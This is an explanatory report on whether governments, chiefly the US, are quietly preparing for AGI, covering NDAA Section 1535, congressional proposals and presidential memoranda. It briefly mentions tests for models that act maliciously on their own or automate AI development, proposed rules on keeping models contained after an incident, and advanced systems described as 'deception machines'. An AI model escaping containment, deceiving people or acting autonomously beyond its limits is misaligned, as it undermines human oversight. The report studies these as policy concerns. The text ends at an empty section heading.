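# Are governments quietly preparing for artificial general intelligence? The evidence on official plans and timelines

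## What the claim means and what counts as evidence

Since early 2025, a claim has circulated that governments expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) within a few years and are preparing for it out of public view. AGI is, roughly, AI that matches human experts across nearly all cognitive work. The best-known version of the claim is *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, a 4 March 2025 episode of the New York Times podcast The Ezra Klein Show. Its host, Ezra Klein, had heard from people in AI companies and in government that AGI would come "inside of two to three years". His guest Ben Buchanan, the White House's special adviser on AI until that January, doubted that AGI in the full sense would quite arrive within four years.

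Later accounts dropped that caution. Marketing AI Institute's *The Government Knows AGI Is Coming (And We’re Not Ready)* described the conversation as news that the government was "actively preparing" for AGI. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* described it as a forecast of "transformative AI" before the end of the decade, which is a vaguer concept with a looser timeline.

The headline combines four claims: that AGI is near, that a government believes so, that it acts on the belief, and that it hides what it does. Any of these can be true without the others. A government can believe AGI is near and do little about it. It can prepare without believing, as people insure houses they don't expect to burn. It can hide AI work that has nothing to do with AGI. It can also believe AGI is near and be wrong. *Ezra Klein's new take on AGI*, a quick reply to Klein by Gary Marcus,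 a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, put the chance of AGI within two to three years at almost zero. It argued that companies with a stake in the belief had "fooled a lot of people in government". Marcus's technical case relied on the failings of GPT-4.5, which newer models have long since overtaken, but his point about where officials get their beliefs doesn't depend on that case. If ten officials all heard the same forecast from the same three companies, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the forecast itself.

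The term "the government" is also imprecise. In *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that a government is too large and diffuse to know anything this complicated, although particular people, teams and perhaps agencies may. Another noted that Buchanan's account concerned an administration that had already left office. A claim that names an office and a date is more useful than one about "governments", if only because readers can check it.

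### What AGI and superintelligence mean

AGI has no agreed definition, and official texts define it differently or not at all. The term began in technical papers, and Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that its meaning has since shifted. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines AGI as performing at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard instead. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group hostile to the idea of AGI, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft tied AGI to $100 billion in profits.

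Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds humans across all domains. Genewein and colleagues specify that it would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. A program that beats everyone at the board game Go does not qualify, because it is superior only at Go. In practice, the line between AGI and superintelligence may blur. Current models already surpass people in many respects, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks from the start.

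The definition of AGI affects when people would say it has arrived. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on ten equally weighted abilities and gave it a total of 57 per cent, with full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. Someone who judges AGI by written examinations might have considered GPT-5 close, but someone who expects AGI to run a year-long project would not, because that requires remembering work from one week to the next.

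Newer models have since surpassed those scores. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that for him personally "we're there". AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither man offered a definition, a test or a threshold. Even a fixed test left room for dispute, because Astra's score depended on the software around it. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a model must work out the goals of unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next.

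Forecasts diverge in the same way. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a Korean essay on whether such predictions can ever be graded, compares two of them. The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* includes the prediction "AGI 2027" without defining AGI. A panel of experts and practised forecasters gave a median answer of 2050 under a strict definition, which required AI to outdo the top tenth of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work for at most five times the human cost. Part of that gap surely comes from asking different people, and the panel answered in spring, before Astra.

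*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) cites a survey in which experts expected unaided machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, and expected the full automation of labour only by 2116. These forecasts are out of date, but they are 69 years apart even though the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. So when an official "expects AGI by 2028", the year means little until one knows what the official would count as AGI. Researchers at Google DeepMind argue in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) that the lack of solid measures also makes it hard for policymakers to write effective rules.

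### Four kinds of preparation and three kinds of quiet

Preparation can mean any of four activities.

- Monitoring: tracking how capable AI has become, for instance by testing models before their release.
- Planning for effects: working out what AGI would do to jobs, defence or public finances, and who would respond.
- Controlling developers: making companies delay, change or withhold their models, whether by law or by private request.
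- Building: directing and funding the creation of AGI as a state programme, in other words a national AGI project.

"Preparing for AGI" can mean monitoring AI development or running a national project to build AGI, so a reader who hears that a government is testing models may easily assume it is secretly building AGI. Monitoring is cheap, and a government that thinks AGI unlikely still has good reason to do it. A national project is much stronger evidence of belief in AGI, because it is so expensive that few governments would pay for one without some real expectation of success.

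Control is harder to interpret, because it can come from fears that have little to do with AGI. In December 2026, Jim VandeHei of the news site Axios reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that at least three leading AI companies had told the US National Security Agency (NSA), the country's code-breaking agency, of unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that might help to defeat encryption. He says the administration asked them to pause that work. He also reports that the NSA scrutinises unreleased models more closely than the public knew and occasionally slows them, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He names no sources. If he is right, the US government has some hidden control over AI developers, but that would not show that it believes in AGI, since an agency that guards codes would worry about a threat to encryption whatever it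 thought of AGI.

"Quietly" can mean three things, and each calls for a different kind of search. Some work is classified, so disclosing it is illegal. Other work is unclassified, but officials choose not to release the details. Much of the American process for vetting advanced models seems to fall into this second category. By August 2026 the public knew the process existed, but many of its details were still confidential, as Tucker reported in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (2026). The rest is public but little noticed. In October 2024, for example, President Biden signed a national security memorandum that, among other things, offered AI companies help in protecting their work from spies, but few people outside the field read about it.

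Some preparation is public. In October 2026, President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026).

### What counts as an official timeline

Journalists attach the phrase "the government expects" to dates of very unequal standing. From most to least official, they are:

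1. A forecast that a government body has adopted as its own. Staff have drafted and cleared it, and the body must answer for it later. Strictly speaking, nothing else is an official timeline.
2. A planning scenario, meaning a possible future that a government describes in order to prepare for it. A town's flood plan does not predict a flood this year.
3. A statement by a serving official, who has current access but may be voicing a private opinion, or arguing for a budget.
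4. A recollection by a former official, who can speak more freely, and whose inside knowledge stops on the day of departure.
5. A report of what unnamed officials think. Readers cannot tell how senior these people are, how many there are or what they want.

The order reflects how firmly a government stands behind a date, not whether the date is right. A scenario ranks above a remark because an institution has put it in writing, but a frank remark from a well-placed official may be a better guide to what people inside government expect. A survey does not rank higher because it is large. *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans...* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a survey in which dozens of current and former US officials put the chance of humans losing control of AI at 10 per cent or more, but they were giving personal opinions, not any agency's position.

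### Four questions for any piece of evidence

The same four questions apply to any piece of evidence, whether a leaked slide or a senator's speech: who said it, what that person could have known, whether a document exists, and whether the evidence would look the same if the claim were false.

Checking who made a claim rules out many stories as evidence of government plans. In November 2026 Nextgov, a news site about technology in the US government, carried an article on superintelligence arriving as soon as the following year. Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026) attributes that forecast to experts, and its appearance on a site that officials read does not make it the government's. What a speaker could have known also depends on which post they held and when. A White House adviser who left in January 2025 can describe what colleagues believed until then, but has no inside knowledge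 of their successors' plans.

A document has fixed wording that other people can read, and persistent requests sometimes get one released. The group Protect Democracy filed a records request and then a lawsuit over the undisclosed framework the US government uses to evaluate new models, and the government released 132 pages in response. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, describes the framework as only "very partly" revealed. It can therefore be certain that a policy exists while its contents remain largely unknown.

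The last question does most of the work, and a little arithmetic makes it exact. Evidence changes the odds on a claim by a ratio:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of this evidence if the claim is true ÷ chance of this evidence if the claim is false)

If evidence is equally likely whether or not a government is preparing for AGI, its likelihood ratio is one and it shouldn't change our estimate. The vocabulary in American government documents is now close to meeting that condition. On 29 September 2026 the White House published the order that Robles described in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). The order renames AI as "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). An office with "super intelligence"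 in its name may therefore handle nothing more advanced than chatbots, and the name of the Super Intelligence Force doesn't indicate what its members expect.

Government support for the AI industry is also ambiguous evidence of preparation for AGI. The AI Now Institute describes the US government under both Biden and Trump as the "chief enabler" of American AI companies against their competitors. Officials who want to help those companies compete would offer investment and light regulation whether or not they thought AGI was close.

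### Why silence is weak evidence, and when it grows stronger

The lack of proof of a secret programme is usually only weak evidence against the claim, though doubters often cite it. A well-run secret programme would leave almost the same public record as no programme at all.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader initially gives a 10 per cent chance to some small hidden effort, which would have an 80 per cent chance of staying out of the news. Without any such effort, silence is practically certain. The ratio of these two probabilities of silence is 0.8, so silence lowers the reader's estimate from 10 per cent to about 8. The NSA's dealings with the AI companies were an effort of this sort. A handful of organisations talked in private, with no new buildings or visible spending, and by VandeHei's account the secret "held for months", so the silence that summer was not proof of inaction.

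A lack of evidence counts more strongly against the existence of a secret project when the project would be large and many people have looked for it. A programme that needs vast computing power, thousands of specialists and billions in public money could be exposed in many ways. If such a programme had only a 10 per cent chance of leaving no visible trace, a reader who initially saw a 10 per cent chance that it existed should lower that estimate to about 1 per cent after finding none. This reasoning holds only if the activity normally leaves traces, competent people have searched in the right places, and enough time has passed for leaks and audits.

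Government silence can never support the claim, however, because silence is at least as likely if there is no programme as if there is a secret one. Anyone who treats missing evidence as a sign of a good cover-up has made the claim impossible to disprove.

### An invented headline, tested

A hypothetical news story is headlined "Pentagon quietly readies for AGI by 2028, insiders say". It cites two unnamed people, a slide titled "AGI 2028: consequences for supply" and a job advertisement for an analyst of "advanced AI futures".

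Far down, the article mentions that one of its two unnamed sources works for a contractor that ran a two-day workshop and that the other attended it. They could know what the participants discussed, but they couldn't see the department's budget or its classified work, so on those matters they are passing on rumour.

The slide exists, and a copy is online. It is one of four slides with different scenarios, in which AGI arrives in 2028, in 2035, in 2050 or never. The 2028 date is therefore a planning scenario, but the headline presents it as a forecast.

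The slide would very probably exist even if the Pentagon did not expect AGI by 2028, because military planners routinely write scenarios for events they consider unlikely. If the chance of such a slide is 95 per cent when the department expects AGI by then and 80 per cent when it does not, the likelihood ratio is about 1.2. A reader who initially saw a 20 per cent chance that the department expects AGI by 2028 should then raise that to roughly 23 per cent. The job advertisement is even weaker evidence, since a large department hires analysts to study the future in any year.

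Part of the Pentagon is planning for the effects of AGI, in work that is unclassified and unpublicised. This is a narrower claim than the headline makes. The story contains no official timeline and no evidence about whether the department is building AGI or whether AGI will arrive by 2028. A signed memorandum adopting the 2028 date would change this verdict, as would a large budget request that made sense only if the date were right.

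## What US law requires and what Congress has proposed

The most important document on American preparation for AGI is a public law, Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026. It creates a committee of senior Pentagon officials to plan for AI more advanced than anything that now exists, including AGI. The NDAA sets US defence policy, and Congress has passed one every year since 1961. The 2026 act became law on 18 December 2025. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) notes that it fills 1,259 pages, and its AI provisions can easily go unreported. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) counts nearly two dozen of them, many meant to get AI into military use faster.

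### Section 1535, clause by clause

Clause (a) of *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025) gave the secretary of defence until 1 April 2026 to establish the committee. The text is in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws.

Clauses (b) and (c) set out its membership. Thirteen officials are members because of their posts: the deputy secretary of defence, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the deputy heads of the five armed services and of the National Guard Bureau, four under secretaries (for acquisition, research, intelligence and finance), and the chief digital and AI officer. The deputy secretary and the vice chairman are co-chairs. The secretary may add representatives from the services, defence innovation centres and elsewhere in the department. No AI company or civilian agency is guaranteed a seat.

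Clause (d) gives the committee six duties:

1. Write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any existing ones, and for reducing their risks. The clause expressly includes systems that "approach or achieve" AGI.
2. Analyse the forecast path of technologies that could enable AGI, "across multiple time horizons". The list includes current frontier models, agentic algorithms (programs that pursue a goal through many steps), neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain), cognitive science, infrastructure and new chip designs.
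3. Assess where adversaries may take AI, including any pursuit of AGI.
4. Study how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect the department's own networks and its future commanders.
5. Develop a strategy for adopting such AI, with safeguards for human decision-making, ways for people to override the machine, an estimate of the money and staff required, and measurable goals.
6. Analyse the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI, again including AGI, and develop defences.

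Clause (e) requires the committee to meet at least once every three months. Clause (f) requires the deputy secretary to report the committee's findings to the congressional defence committees by 31 January 2027. The report must be unclassified but may have a classified annex, and the department must publish the unclassified part. Clause (g) ends the arrangement on 31 December 2027. Clause (h) defines "artificial intelligence", by reference to an older law, and "innovation ecosystem", but it does not define AGI.

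Section 1535 covers monitoring and planning for effects, two of the four kinds of preparation. It doesn't give the Pentagon power over developers or instruct it to build anything, and it contains no timeline. The second duty could produce one, because the committee has to analyse forecasts and might adopt one of them. A date in the January report would then be an official timeline in the strict sense. Section 1535 is also a poor example of hidden work because it includes a duty to publish, although findings from the third and sixth duties, which concern adversaries, could easily end up in the annex.

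So far the section has been quiet mainly because few people have noticed it. Even the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), a guide to the new law for members of Congress and their aides, gives it only one sentence, which describes a committee on "advanced AI strategy" and doesn't mention AGI.

### How the AGI committee became a committee on AI futures

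On 31 July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a bill to create the committee under a more explicit name, the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". The committee's named members, co-chairs and three deadlines later became law unchanged, but other parts of the bill changed a good deal.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
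|---|---|---|
| Subject | AGI | "Advanced" AI, with AGI as one case |
| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Technologies to study | Those that "would support" achieving AGI | Those that "could enable" AGI, over several time horizons |
| Adversaries | Their path "towards the goal" of AGI | Their uses of AI, including "any pursuit" of AGI |
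| Strategy for adoption | For AGI | For "advanced or general purpose" AI |
| Ways to pay | Purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees among the options | Broad needs for money, staff and infrastructure |
| Human control | Ethical and policy guardrails | The same, plus technical guardrails and human override |
| Meetings | No minimum | At least quarterly |

Rounds wrote as though AGI could certainly be built and the Pentagon's adversaries were already pursuing it. The enacted wording treats both as possibilities. It also drops the passage on purchase commitments and loan guarantees, which governments use to get an industry to build something. That passage was the closest the bill came to giving the government a role in building AGI, and without it the committee is only a planning body.

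The change from AGI to "general purpose" AI is easy to miss. An ordinary chatbot that can draft a letter and check a spreadsheet is already general-purpose, whether or not anyone considers it AGI. Basumallik and colleagues slightly overstate the fourth and fifth duties by paraphrasing them as covering "AGI". AGI would presumably count as advanced AI, but the committee could fulfil both duties by studying products already on sale.

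Rounds's definition of AGI stayed in the draft NDAA for some time after July. Kraus found it in an earlier version of the bill, so someone removed it before the final vote. The law contains no explanation. When the compromise text came out, DefenseScoop's *NDAA would mandate new DOD steering committee on artificial general intelligence* had to use IBM's definition to explain the committee's purpose. The missing definition may matter more in January 2027. The committee could comply with the law by choosing a strict definition and reporting that AGI is remote, or by choosing a loose one and reporting that it is near.

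### Planning without believing in a date

On 18 September 2025, between Rounds's bill and the final act, about 80 people close to Congress met in the Capitol for a roundtable on how to prepare for AGI, though they could not define it or say when it would arrive. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) is the organisers' account. The federation, a non-profit that works on science and security policy, held the roundtable with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI and helped to fund the event. Two Democratic members of the House, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part, as did experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and other institutions. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not who said it.

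The participants disagreed about what AGI is. One described it as general mental labour, such as "millions of programmers", that could be scaled up as far as computing power allowed. Another thought of sufficiently advanced systems as "deception machines" that would leave governments and armies in lasting uncertainty. A third focused on whether a system could speed up AI research. They largely agreed that school-style tests, such as the law school admissions exam, were a poor measure of AGI.

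Estimates of when AGI would arrive also varied widely, and some participants warned against basing policy on any one of them. But several noted that experts' forecasts of the time remaining had been getting shorter. Given this uncertainty, most participants concluded that planning should begin early, with "no-regrets" actions that would be worth taking whether AGI came soon, late or never. These included war games, independent testing and a central office for AI risk modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center.

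The organisers chose the guests, so their broad support for preparation is unsurprising. The reasoning is still useful for judging section 1535, because a legislator could accept all of it and vote for the committee without any view on when AGI will arrive. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, reasoned the same way the following March in a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, which Banks's office published as *Banks Outlines Priorities for Pentagon's U.S.—China AI Strategy as Tech Rivalry Intensifies* (2026). Banks wrote that many experts expect AI to match or surpass people soon at various tasks, including AI research, but that "we do not know" whether progress will be fast or slow. He thought it wise to prepare for several possibilities.

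According to the roundtable account, the government had "yet to develop robust contingency plans" for dangerous future systems, and several speakers called its existing efforts fragmented. People from national security institutions attended, so the account is modest evidence that no secret plans existed in September 2025. It isn't stronger evidence because those attendees may not have known of such plans or may have been unable to mention them.

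### Whether the committee exists

No public record shows that the Pentagon has set up the committee. Basumallik and colleagues found no public material, as of 30 June 2026, on whether it had met the April deadline or held a first meeting. One web search and one news search for the committee's name in December 2026 found no later announcement or published work. Axios' *Senator pitches Chinese AI questions in Hegseth letter* (2026) called the committee "nascent" in March, but that was before the deadline, and the word may mean only that the law had provided for the committee.

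We can infer very little from this silence. Section 1535 does not require the Pentagon to announce the committee's creation, publish its minutes or tell Congress that it has met. From outside, a committee that met every quarter would look the same as one that had never met. Banks had asked for a staff briefing within 60 days, by early May, but such briefings are private. The first real test comes on 31 January 2027, when a report is due. If none appears, the most likely explanation will be delay, since agencies often miss deadlines that Congress sets for reports, but there will at least be a specific document to ask for.

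Basumallik and colleagues give reasons to expect little from the committee, even if it exists. Congress gave it no staff or budget. Depending on when it first convened, it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. Its members already run large parts of the armed forces, so they may send deputies with less authority, who could draft a report that satisfies Congress but postpones the hard disagreements. Still, a legal deadline can force a department to look at a problem it would otherwise neglect, and the Pentagon has used committees of this kind to push software modernisation and autonomous systems. The committee also has eleven months left after the report, with nothing more it must deliver. Whether it does anything useful in that time will probably depend on how hard Congress presses.

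Banks suggested in his letter that the committee estimate the gap between American and Chinese models, find out how Chinese officials think about AGI, and ask whether AI that improves AI could give one country a lasting lead. He also wanted to know how well the United States could detect a secret Chinese AI project from its use of power, cooling and chips. He asked for the department's "current estimate" of the gap between the two countries' models, so he assumed that it already had one. But the letter mentions no Pentagon forecast of when AGI will arrive. If the department had quietly made one, Banks either did not know or chose not to say so.

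### "Four months to prepare for AGI"

The compromise text that negotiators released in early December 2025 gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026, a little under four months, to form a committee. A headline that month gave the Pentagon "four months to prepare for AGI", which made the committee deadline sound like a government forecast that AGI would arrive by April. DefenseScoop reported the same text at the time without that mistake, writing that the Pentagon would have to establish the panel "no later than April 1, 2026" and that the panel would report the following January.

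The rest of the section shows that the April 2026 date is not a forecast of AGI. If Congress had expected AGI by then, it would hardly have asked for a first report ten months later. Rounds's bill contained the same date in July 2025, so a headline that summer could have announced "eight months to prepare for AGI". The supposed forecast would later have shrunk to four months, even though the wording about AGI had not changed.

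Third, the neighbouring section 1534 sets the same deadline, 1 April 2026, for creating a task force on AI "sandboxes", closed computing environments where staff can try out AI tools safely. Such dates arise because a new law usually allows a few months to set up whatever it requires. Section 1533, which concerns the AI models that the Pentagon already uses, has later deadlines. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the framework for assessing those models is not due until June 2027, and the assessments themselves may wait until January 2028. These deadlines give little sign that Congress expected AGI in the spring of 2026.

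### Harrigan's AGI Preparedness Initiative

In June 2026 Representative Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, proposed a much larger measure for the next year's act. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would have created an "AGI Preparedness Initiative" under the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Representative John Moolenaar of Michigan had already proposed a Pentagon initiative on advanced AI and competition with China in his *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025). Moolenaar's text dates from August 2025, three weeks before the roundtable at the Capitol, so the idea did not begin at the roundtable.

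Harrigan's amendment does define AGI, as AI that matches or exceeds "human expert performance across a wide variety of domains". Its examples include nuclear, chemical and biological applications, hacking, persuasion, acting autonomously and self-improvement. Rounds had asked about most cognitive tasks, whereas Harrigan's examples are the abilities that a defence ministry fears. A system could be expert at all of them and still be poor at much ordinary office work. The amendment would also have had the Pentagon write its own definitions of successive tiers of AGI, to guide intelligence, procurement and strategy.

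The initiative's work would have gone well beyond a report:

- War games and other exercises, some of them classified, to find out how AGI could cause a crisis or upset existing military plans.
- Response plans for those crises, including how the Pentagon would work with AI developers and with the companies that run large computing clusters, and a search for gaps in its legal powers.
- Rules to stop the spread of the most dangerous systems, possibly borrowed from the Department of Energy's handling of nuclear secrets.
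- A study of whether to create "a centralized, highly secure, Department-led project" to develop AGI.

The last item would have required the Pentagon to study a possible national AGI project. The study would have examined the project's chain of command, size, location, staff, defences against spies and effects on other countries, and then judged what the project would be worth. (The arguments for and against such a project are covered in the comparison to the Manhattan Project.) A House member proposed this study in June 2026, which makes more sense if he knew of no existing project, although he might not have known about a programme disclosed only to a handful of leaders in Congress.

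Other parts of the amendment would have created an analytical cell to write classified assessments of adversaries' military AI at least once a year and keep a classified database of Chinese programmes, including "assessed capability timelines". Those timelines would have amounted to official dates, though for Chinese military capabilities and not necessarily for AGI. Harrigan's amendment would have required a classified annex in the initiative's annual reports, which section 1535 makes optional. He also wanted every general and admiral to take a course that covered the expected path of AGI. The Pentagon would have had a year to plan how to bring the initiative's findings into its contingency and campaign plans.

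This proposal shows what one member of Congress wanted. If Congress had enacted it, it would be far better evidence of serious preparation than section 1535, because it would take up staff and planning time year after year.

### What became of it

Harrigan's AGI amendment, dated 16 June, came too late for the House Armed Services Committee's version of the fiscal 2027 bill. The committee had finished that version on 4 June with five of his other amendments, according to Ripon Advance's *Harrigan nails down five amendments in committee-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026). He welcomed those on repairs, nuclear power, Chinese optical fibre and allies' ammunition, and did not mention AGI. The AGI amendment therefore had to go through the House Rules Committee, which sent the bill to the floor under a "structured rule" that let members offer only the amendments on the committee's list. That list should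 show whether Harrigan's could reach a vote. The full House passed the bill on 22 July, as Bullis (2026) reported in *House passes $1.14 trillion defense policy bill amid Iran war*.

Harrigan had asked for his section to go at the end of subtitle B of title II, which covers research programmes. It is not in that subtitle in the text that House and Senate negotiators later agreed, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). None of the subtitle's 28 sections concerns AGI, and the only one with artificial intelligence in its title is a small trial of software that guards the data behind AI systems. The bill runs to 4,110 pages and could still mention AGI elsewhere, because negotiators can move a provision. Last year's committee ended up in title XV, among cyberspace matters.

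The summer drafts gave little sign that AGI was a priority. The main AI provisions that Basumallik and colleagues picked out covered autonomous weapons, purchasing, the use of AI agents, reports of AI incidents and adversaries' abilities, and none was about AGI.

The bill was not yet law when the House Armed Services Committee released it on 8 December 2026. Smith (2026), in *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*, reported that the Rules Committee planned to take it up the next day and that the Senate wanted to combine it with other legislation, including a government funding measure. Even if it passes, the bill would set policy but provide no money, because it is an authorisation act. Meanwhile, Section 1535 remains in force, including its January deadline.

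### Three proposals to regulate the developers

Some members of Congress want to regulate the companies that build advanced AI, which the defence bills barely attempt. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compares the three proposals that stood out in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, have it evaluate frontier models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. None had become law by then.

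The FRONTIER Act has made the most visible progress. It began as part of a broader AI bill, and its bipartisan sponsors introduced it separately in July, with audits and transparency reports for frontier developers (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, pressed for a committee session on it in September and for new language on containment, which means keeping a model inside the systems meant to hold it. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, linked his push to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The revised version, from Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, still sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company releases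 an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

Each design implies an assumption about how fast AI will progress. A law built on audits and reports works best if regulators have time to read about a problem and respond before the next model makes the report obsolete. Subramanyam's request for containment rules suggests that he, at least, saw a danger that might arise before an audit could catch it. The MONITOR Act's main check comes at release, which is early enough if the harm begins when the public gets the model, but late if progress is so fast that a company's unreleased models are already improving their successors. Of the three, only the SAFE AI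 Act treats the pace of progress as something to regulate, and its evaluators inside the companies would let officials see models before release.

Yet most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start around July 2028. In March 2025, Klein's contacts expected AGI in "two to three years", a period that would already have ended. The Act's drafters may expect AGI later than that, or they may have given a new regulator the usual time to hire staff and write rules. As with the Pentagon's April deadline, the date is when an office must be ready, and is only weak evidence of when anyone expects AGI.

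## What US agencies do and what they keep undisclosed

The executive branch has done much more about advanced AI than Congress has, but its main documents do not describe that work as preparation for AGI. President Biden signed the *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* on 24 October 2024. The Trump administration released *America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. In June 2026, Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* and the *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* three days apart. NSPM-11 cancelled and replaced Biden's memorandum.

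Neither memorandum mentions AGI, nor does the executive order. The term is also missing from the Action Plan's introduction, its long first part on innovation, and the titles of its 30 policy areas. The closest wording in each document is much vaguer.

| Document | Nearest wording to AGI | Kind of preparation | Secret part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's memorandum, October 2024 | AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" | Mostly monitoring | Classified annex |
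| Action Plan, July 2025 | "Future breakthroughs" may transform what AI can do | Some monitoring, some planning for effects on jobs | No annex |
| Executive order, 2 June 2026 | "Advanced AI capabilities" | Monitoring, with voluntary early access to models | Classified tests |
| Trump's memorandum, 5 June 2026 | "Next-generation AI systems" | Mostly the government's own use of AI, which is none of the four kinds | New classified annex |

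The absence of the term "AGI" is weak evidence about what officials believed. Buchanan was the White House's AI adviser when Biden signed the 2024 memorandum, and a little over four months later he discussed with Klein how soon AGI might come. People who take AGI seriously may still leave it out of a public document, if only because an agency can't easily carry out an instruction that depends on an undefined term. The instructions themselves are better evidence because they show what the presidents wanted agencies to do.

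### Biden's memorandum of 2024

According to Biden's memorandum, nobody can predict technological change with certainty, but the forces behind recent progress in AI "show little sign of abating". These forces were better algorithms, more efficient hardware, growing investment and larger sets of training data. The memorandum gives no date and does not name a level of ability that AI will reach, so it contains no official timeline.

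Most of the orders relevant to AGI concern monitoring. Biden gave the AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, 180 days to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. Its staff were to check whether a model could help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, carry out malicious acts on its own, or automate the development of other models with the same abilities. The NSA had 120 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability. The Energy Department was to test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons within 30 days of receiving it.

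The test for automated AI development is the most relevant to AGI, because a model that can build its successors could speed up all other AI progress. The request for this test suggests officials thought the ability might appear fairly soon, though the order covered "current and near-future" systems generally, and a cautious tester would include this danger even if it seemed very unlikely.

The memorandum offered AI companies substantial help, including faster visas for foreign specialists and quicker permits for power lines and data centres, but gave the government no power over the companies. It didn't start a national AGI project, and Biden left building frontier models to private companies. The closest it came to one was an Energy Department pilot to test a method of training and running models at frontier scale with "federated" data, which stays in several places instead of one central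 store.

The memorandum has a classified annex that covers further national security matters, including how to counter adversaries' use of AI. The annex must have contained tasks, because agencies had to report every year on what they had done to carry out both it and the public text. Outsiders cannot tell whether any of those tasks concerned AGI.

### The Action Plan and Trump's memorandum

The Action Plan presents AI as a race for "global dominance" that the United States must win as it won the space race. Some of its promises would be odd if the government expected AGI soon. For example, the White House told workers that AI would improve their lives by "complementing their work—not replacing it". But politicians have obvious reasons to reassure workers whatever they privately expect, so this is only weak evidence against the claim that the government expects AGI soon.

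The same plan would have the Labor Department set up a research hub to study a range of scenarios for how AI could affect jobs, without forecasting which will occur. Intelligence agencies would gather information on foreign frontier AI projects, and the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would lead work on understanding and controlling AI systems. The plan says developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and gives this as a reason for caution in defence, where lives are at stake.

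Trump's memorandum of June 2026 is mainly about getting existing products to soldiers and spies faster. The White House directed agencies to make the most advanced commercial models widely available to national security staff "without delay", and to buy them from several suppliers. It also ordered a new classified annex within 90 days, or by early September.

A reader looking for a hidden AGI programme might stop at two passages. One asks for a plan to build high-security computing facilities for "next-generation AI systems operating at scale". The other lets agencies develop AI themselves when commercial products are unsuitable. A secret AGI project would need both, but so would an intelligence agency that wanted to run an ordinary commercial model on files too sensitive to leave the building. The memorandum prefers commercial technology where it is suitable, and that makes the second explanation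 more likely. (The Genesis Mission, through which the Energy Department is to apply AI to national security, belongs with the comparison to the Manhattan Project.)

The memorandum contains some contingency planning. It told agencies to begin setting up a reserve of AI experts from outside government whom officials could call on. Such a reserve would be useful in an AGI crisis, but it would be just as useful after a large cyberattack.

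### How the Commerce Department tests models

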